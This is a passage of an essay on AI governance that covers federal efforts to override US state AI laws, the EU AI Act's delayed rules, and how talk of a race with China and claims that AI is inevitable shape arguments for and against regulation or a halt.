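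| December 2025 | President Trump | Ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money |
| March 2026 | White House | Asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| May 2026 | Colorado | Replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original |
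| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Sought comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict |
| November 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan | Proposed that a federal law should let states keep stricter rules |

None of the federal actions was a law passed by Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to override state laws. Many states were increasingly regulating AI in June 2026, six months after Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are* (2026).

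Federal pressure may have led Colorado to weaken its AI law. The new law relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center said it removed many important safety and testing requirements. But Governor Jared Polis expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and companies lobbied against it from the start, so the state might have weakened it without any threat from Washington.

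In Congress, the draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. But on 19 November, about two weeks after her party won control of Congress, Trahan proposed protecting stricter state laws. The timing suggests that the election influenced this change more than any new argument about China did.

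Supporters of a ban on these state laws invoked the race with China, even though the dispute was not about halting AI development and the laws mostly require companies to disclose risks, accept audits or report accidents. If people argue that even these rules risk losing the race, it is much harder to get a slowdown seriously considered.

### Europe's delayed rules

Governments have also used the claim that AI is inevitable to argue for intervention. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of the national AI strategies of China, the US, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and took this as a reason for political leadership and intervention, but they chose different policies.

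France and Germany are also bound by the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in 2024 and imposes stricter rules on riskier uses of AI. Another study that Oldenburg and Papyshev describe examined 302 responses to the draft Act and found basic disagreement about how far, if at all, law can or should guide technology.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the European Commission to delay important parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for Europe to compete. The Commission said there would be no pause, but in November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as software used in hiring, by up to 16 months.

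Competition was one reason. Another was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, which would have been a problem even if Europe had no rivals. Still, the Commission had proposed pausing AI regulation but never AI development. It also moved a deadline less than five months after insisting that the deadline was fixed, so official statements that a policy cannot change deserve some scepticism too.

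### What talk of a race does

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race, of actually racing, and of somebody winning. They argued that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing, because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation between rivals harder. Their argument was conceptual, and they did not measure how much harm such talk does.

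In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American companies and officials were increasingly describing a race with China to superintelligence, although there was little evidence that China had entered one. He also argued that this account was being used to oppose regulation. The evidence about China's aims is mixed, but his warning applies even if some Chinese leaders want superintelligence, because American talk of global dominance gives other Chinese leaders a reason to agree with them.

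Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment on how such messages affect the public. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), they surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, the US and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged the US to invest heavily to stay ahead, the second warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third added an appeal to common humanity.

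Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The article about staying ahead made little difference to the answers. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, reducing average agreement with more military investment by 27%. But people agreed only weakly with either policy to begin with, so a 27% drop could be a small change in opinion. Many people supported both policies, and apparently saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

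The experiment cannot show the effect of mentioning China, because everyone read about the arms race, including people who saw no article. The Fox News poll of December 2025 has the same limitation. A direct test would mention China to a random half of the respondents and ask everyone the same question about regulation. With 2,000 people, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be at most

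1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

The test could miss an effect smaller than that, but one that small would hardly matter when 8 in 10 voters chose care over speed in a question that mentioned China. The race argument may work better on officials, who would be blamed if the US fell behind, but neither survey tested it on officials.

### Inevitability among critics and safety advocates

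People who distrust the AI industry also make forecasts that seem to leave little room for choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three groups:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity;
- Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* presents technology and free markets as the way to solve humanity's material problems;
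- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with AI's harms to marginalized people.

One paper concludes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen and DAIR all make deterministic arguments, because each describes a future that is fixed unless people adopt the remedy proposed. The institute's remedy is a global "off switch", Andreessen's is freedom from regulation, and DAIR's is organized resistance by the communities affected.

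This applies the word "deterministic" too broadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to stop AI development because it thinks disaster is nearly certain if development continues. That is close to the opposite of claiming that AI cannot be stopped. DAIR treats refusing to build a harmful system as a real option, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. Even Andreessen, who comes closest to determinism, attacks regulators because he thinks they could cause stagnation.

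Three texts also cannot represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Their comparison is more useful as a warning that readers who are told catastrophe or injustice is almost certain may give up, even if the writer wanted to provoke action. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe critical scholars who think AI's harms are so deeply rooted that governing it is futile, which is an actual claim of inevitability.

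The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects in particular to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. It argues that such talk gives AI a "veneer of inevitability", because people assume that if one company does not build AGI, another will. In the institute's view, this gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does to their citizens.

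AI Now also blames people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. It argues that by describing AI as extremely powerful, they attract users and strengthen the idea that the US must keep the technology from China. It sees increasingly aggressive export controls as one result. This is plausible, and fear of dangerous AI did help motivate the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a warning may be correct even if it encourages a race, and keeping quiet about a danger has risks too.

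AI Now's case rested in part on the claim that AGI was not close, citing a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. AI has advanced so much since then that this evidence now carries little weight. But the complaint about governments doesn't depend on that evidence, because governments can address the harms of existing AI however soon AGI arrives.

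### The case for forecasting that a halt will not happen

Legislators and campaigners have limited time, and an accurate forecast can help them spend it on measures that might pass. Suppose a campaign can work for either a halt, which would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or a law requiring audits, which would reduce it by 1. If the campaign's work would give the halt a 2% chance of passing and the audit law a 40% chance, the expected reduction is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points for the halt and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points for the audit law. The audit law is therefore the better use of the campaign's time.

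At a 5% chance, the halt would be worth 0.5 points and would be the better choice. The forecast is therefore useful only if it is precise enough to distinguish 2% from 5%, and few political forecasts are. The forecast could also be the reason the chance is so low. A halt might have a 5% chance while people are working for it, but if experts persuaded most of them that it was hopeless, the chance might fall to 2%. The experts' forecast would then look accurate, even though it had made the campaign's better option the worse one.

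It also matters who draws the policy conclusion from a forecast. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that members of the new Congress want strict AI laws, but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and it therefore recommends light regulation. The forecast about the veto is sound until January 2029. But Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favours light regulation whoever is president. Legislators who want stricter rules could accept the forecast and still introduce a bill, to build support for it under a later president.

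The defence also assumes that more modest measures have a real chance. In 2023 Blumenthal set aside a pause and proposed licences and a new agency instead, but Congress passed neither. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) still described agreement as elusive, with Trump opposed to regulation.

State laws offer better support for the defence. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws that fell well short of halting development. But the sponsors later asked the companies for a pacing agreement as well, so they had not concluded that modest laws were the most they could hope for.
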